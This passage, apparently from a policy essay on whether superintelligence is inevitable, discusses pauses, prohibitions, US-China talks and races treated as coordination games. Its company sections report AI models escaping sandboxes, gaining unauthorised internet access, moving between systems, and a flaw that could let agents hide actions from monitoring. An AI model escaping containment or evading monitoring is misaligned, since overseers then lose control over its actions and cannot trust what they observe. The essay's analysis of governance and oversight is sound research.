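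Open-weight models are another difficulty, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training has produced), anyone can download, run and modify it, and no government can recall the copies. Companies that publish their weights have sometimes followed the leaders closely. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable one in January 2025. Open models alone can't take anyone past the frontier, since somebody still has to pay to train a more capable system. But they give a newcomer a much more advanced starting point, and they can do some of the newcomer's research.

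Inspectors can find a large data centre from satellite pictures and its demand for electricity, and they can count the chips that factories sell, but it is much harder to verify what the chips are doing. Even insiders can lose track of this. In October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review. One flaw could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The evaluators had OpenAI's consent, and foreign inspectors would find such checks harder still in a country with something to hide.

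None of this makes superintelligence unavoidable. In a stag hunt, an agreement only has to make each side fairly confident that the other will cooperate, and inspectors who miss many violations can still deter cheating. The difficulties are much more serious for a restriction that must last generations than for one that must last ten years.

### Pauses, delays and prohibitions

People often use "stop" to mean three different things. A pause suspends some activity for a limited time. A delay makes superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would. A pause may not cause a delay, since a company can sometimes make up the lost time. A lasting prohibition has no end date and works for as long as people enforce it. A twenty-year delay would refute the claim that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. It would not refute strict inevitability, because superintelligence might still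 arrive eventually whatever anyone did.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes PauseAI, a protest movement that began around the same time and now has chapters in 15 countries. The movement wants to prevent the development of highly capable general-purpose AI until people can control it safely.

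The Institute's statement of October 2025 went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably. Nobody can know in advance how long such a prohibition would last. It might delay development by only a few years if researchers solved the safety problem quickly and the public was convinced, but it would be permanent if they never solved it.

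In *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, governments and large technology companies work together to delay general superintelligence until 2040 so that people have time to make it safe, according to Shaastra's summary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. His group is best known for *AI 2027*, in which AI advances extremely fast, so its members don't appear to doubt the technology. They evidently believe that superintelligence could come soon and that governments could delay it. *AI 2040* shows how the steps towards a delay might fit together, but it gives no evidence that governments will take them.

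Borretti objects that *AI 2040* still ends with people handing the world over to the machines. On this view, superintelligence is a premise of the plan and only its timing is in question, whereas Borretti wants nobody to build it at all, which is a far more demanding goal. If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 65% chance of surviving for 14 years (0.97^14) and about a 5% chance of surviving for a century. The annual risk might fall as countries got used to the agreement, or rise as training became cheaper. Either way, someone can reasonably expect a delay to succeed and still doubt that a prohibition would last.

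### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies on Borretti's list stopped some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company suspended training intended for deployment, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

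OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in ways nobody had foreseen. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

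These pauses show that a company in a race can stop on its own. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no player holds back alone, yet OpenAI did so with no promise that Anthropic or anyone in China would wait. But 11 days is a small delay compared with years of progress, and OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause, because it had already had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will stop briefly for a danger that threatens them directly, but much weaker evidence that a company would hold back for years to prevent a disaster that had not yet begun.

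The pauses also don't seem to have slowed the field much. METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, even though it had suspended some training in the summer.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his emphasis during the year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was untenable. He argued that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought democracies could gain a little time only by denying their rivals chips and using some of the resulting lead to work more carefully.

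In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

In January Amodei had mostly explained why coordination would fail, but now he treated it as something to pursue. His company's commitments changed less than his tone. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can make a company's conduct visible, which would help with any later agreement, but their presence doesn't slow progress. The steps that would slow it still depend on what others do. A player in a stag hunt would talk this way, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted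 to seem cooperative. The commitments will therefore be more informative if a company ever has to give something up to keep one.

### What governments did

The American government declined to slow AI development. On 26 September Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of those three measures limits what a company may train.

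The word "superintelligence" in such documents can mislead. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term includes even chatbots. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. That name does not imply talks about machines that far exceed people, and China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

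The two presidents also agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that this could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other, because it is unclear how the first country could convince the second that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel's value will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

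Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also said that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms, but gave few details.

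Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position would fit a leader who fears superintelligence, but also one who thinks his country is behind, since a mutual slowdown hurts the trailing side less. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, and that the two men expected to meet again in Miami in December.

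Nothing they announced in Shenzhen obliges either country to hold back. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The nuclear precedent suggests that limits are possible but take years to negotiate. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. In the meantime, the Soviet stockpile more than tripled. If governments took nine years to get from a hotline to limits on AI, the limits would arrive in 2035, which is later than many forecasters expect AI to automate its own research.

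### Whether believing in the race causes it

Fisher and Severini suspect that belief in AGI's inevitability may help bring it about. They suggest that the feedback loops that drive ideas about the singularity should include a "competition explosion", in which each rival tries harder in response to the others' efforts.

The two games show when this could happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government's beliefs about its rival make no difference, because building is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, those beliefs decide the outcome. If both governments think the other will probably build, both build, and if both expect restraint, both hold back, so either belief turns out to be correct. The more dangerous superintelligence seems to those who might build it, the more it therefore matters whether they believe others will build it anyway.

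Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail even if it was sound. Governments made bank runs much rarer by insuring deposits, which gave customers a reason to leave their money in the bank. Reliable inspection could similarly give each country a reason to expect the others to hold back on AI.

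The belief that nobody could stop the race to build AI helped to create two more competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men founded OpenAI with others in December 2015, and several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. The belief was not the only cause, since the founders also hoped for great benefits, investors hoped for profit, and Google was already working on AI.

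In his Noema essay on the politics of superintelligence, James O'Sullivan describes how the same belief might work on a larger scale, a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they expect the future to happen, and governments postpone regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, until the prediction looks correct partly because it attracted those resources.

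Each of these steps is plausible, but he doesn't show how large an effect any of them has. Investors may also be responding to models that work and customers who pay for them, and that spending would continue if everyone stopped talking about AGI. He also claims that predictions have always put AGI about five to twenty years away, near enough to justify investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. Many individual forecasts fit this pattern, but the AI Impacts surveys fit it badly, since the researchers surveyed moved their predicted date much closer within eight years. Investment also can't make a prediction come true if the methods it funds don't work, as investors in expert systems found in the 1980s.

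Belief in superintelligence can also slow its development. Jedlička criticises forecasts in which society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, and cites one model of runaway self-improvement based on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. People who expect a machine to take their jobs or kill them are likely to disrupt its development. He suggests the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that people might cause merely because they expect superintelligence. Some of this upheaval has already begun, with groups that support a pause and local campaigns against data centres.

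It is hard to predict whether telling people that superintelligence is inevitable will make them resigned or rebellious. Marion Meyers, an AI researcher who helped compile a list of groups that resist the large AI companies, told Shaastra that people often hear that nobody can stop AI. She took up activism anyway, but others may hear the same thing and give up.

An experiment could measure the effect on ordinary voters. Researchers would give some participants an article that presents superintelligence as unavoidable and others an article that presents it as a choice, keeping the descriptions of its dangers the same, and then ask both groups which rules they support. The questions would need to separate rules that prepare for superintelligence from rules that prevent it, since someone who thinks it inevitable could sensibly want more preparation but no attempt at prevention. Researchers would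 still learn little from the results about the few hundred executives and officials who make the decisions. Better evidence about that group would be whether they change their plans when they learn that a rival has slowed down.
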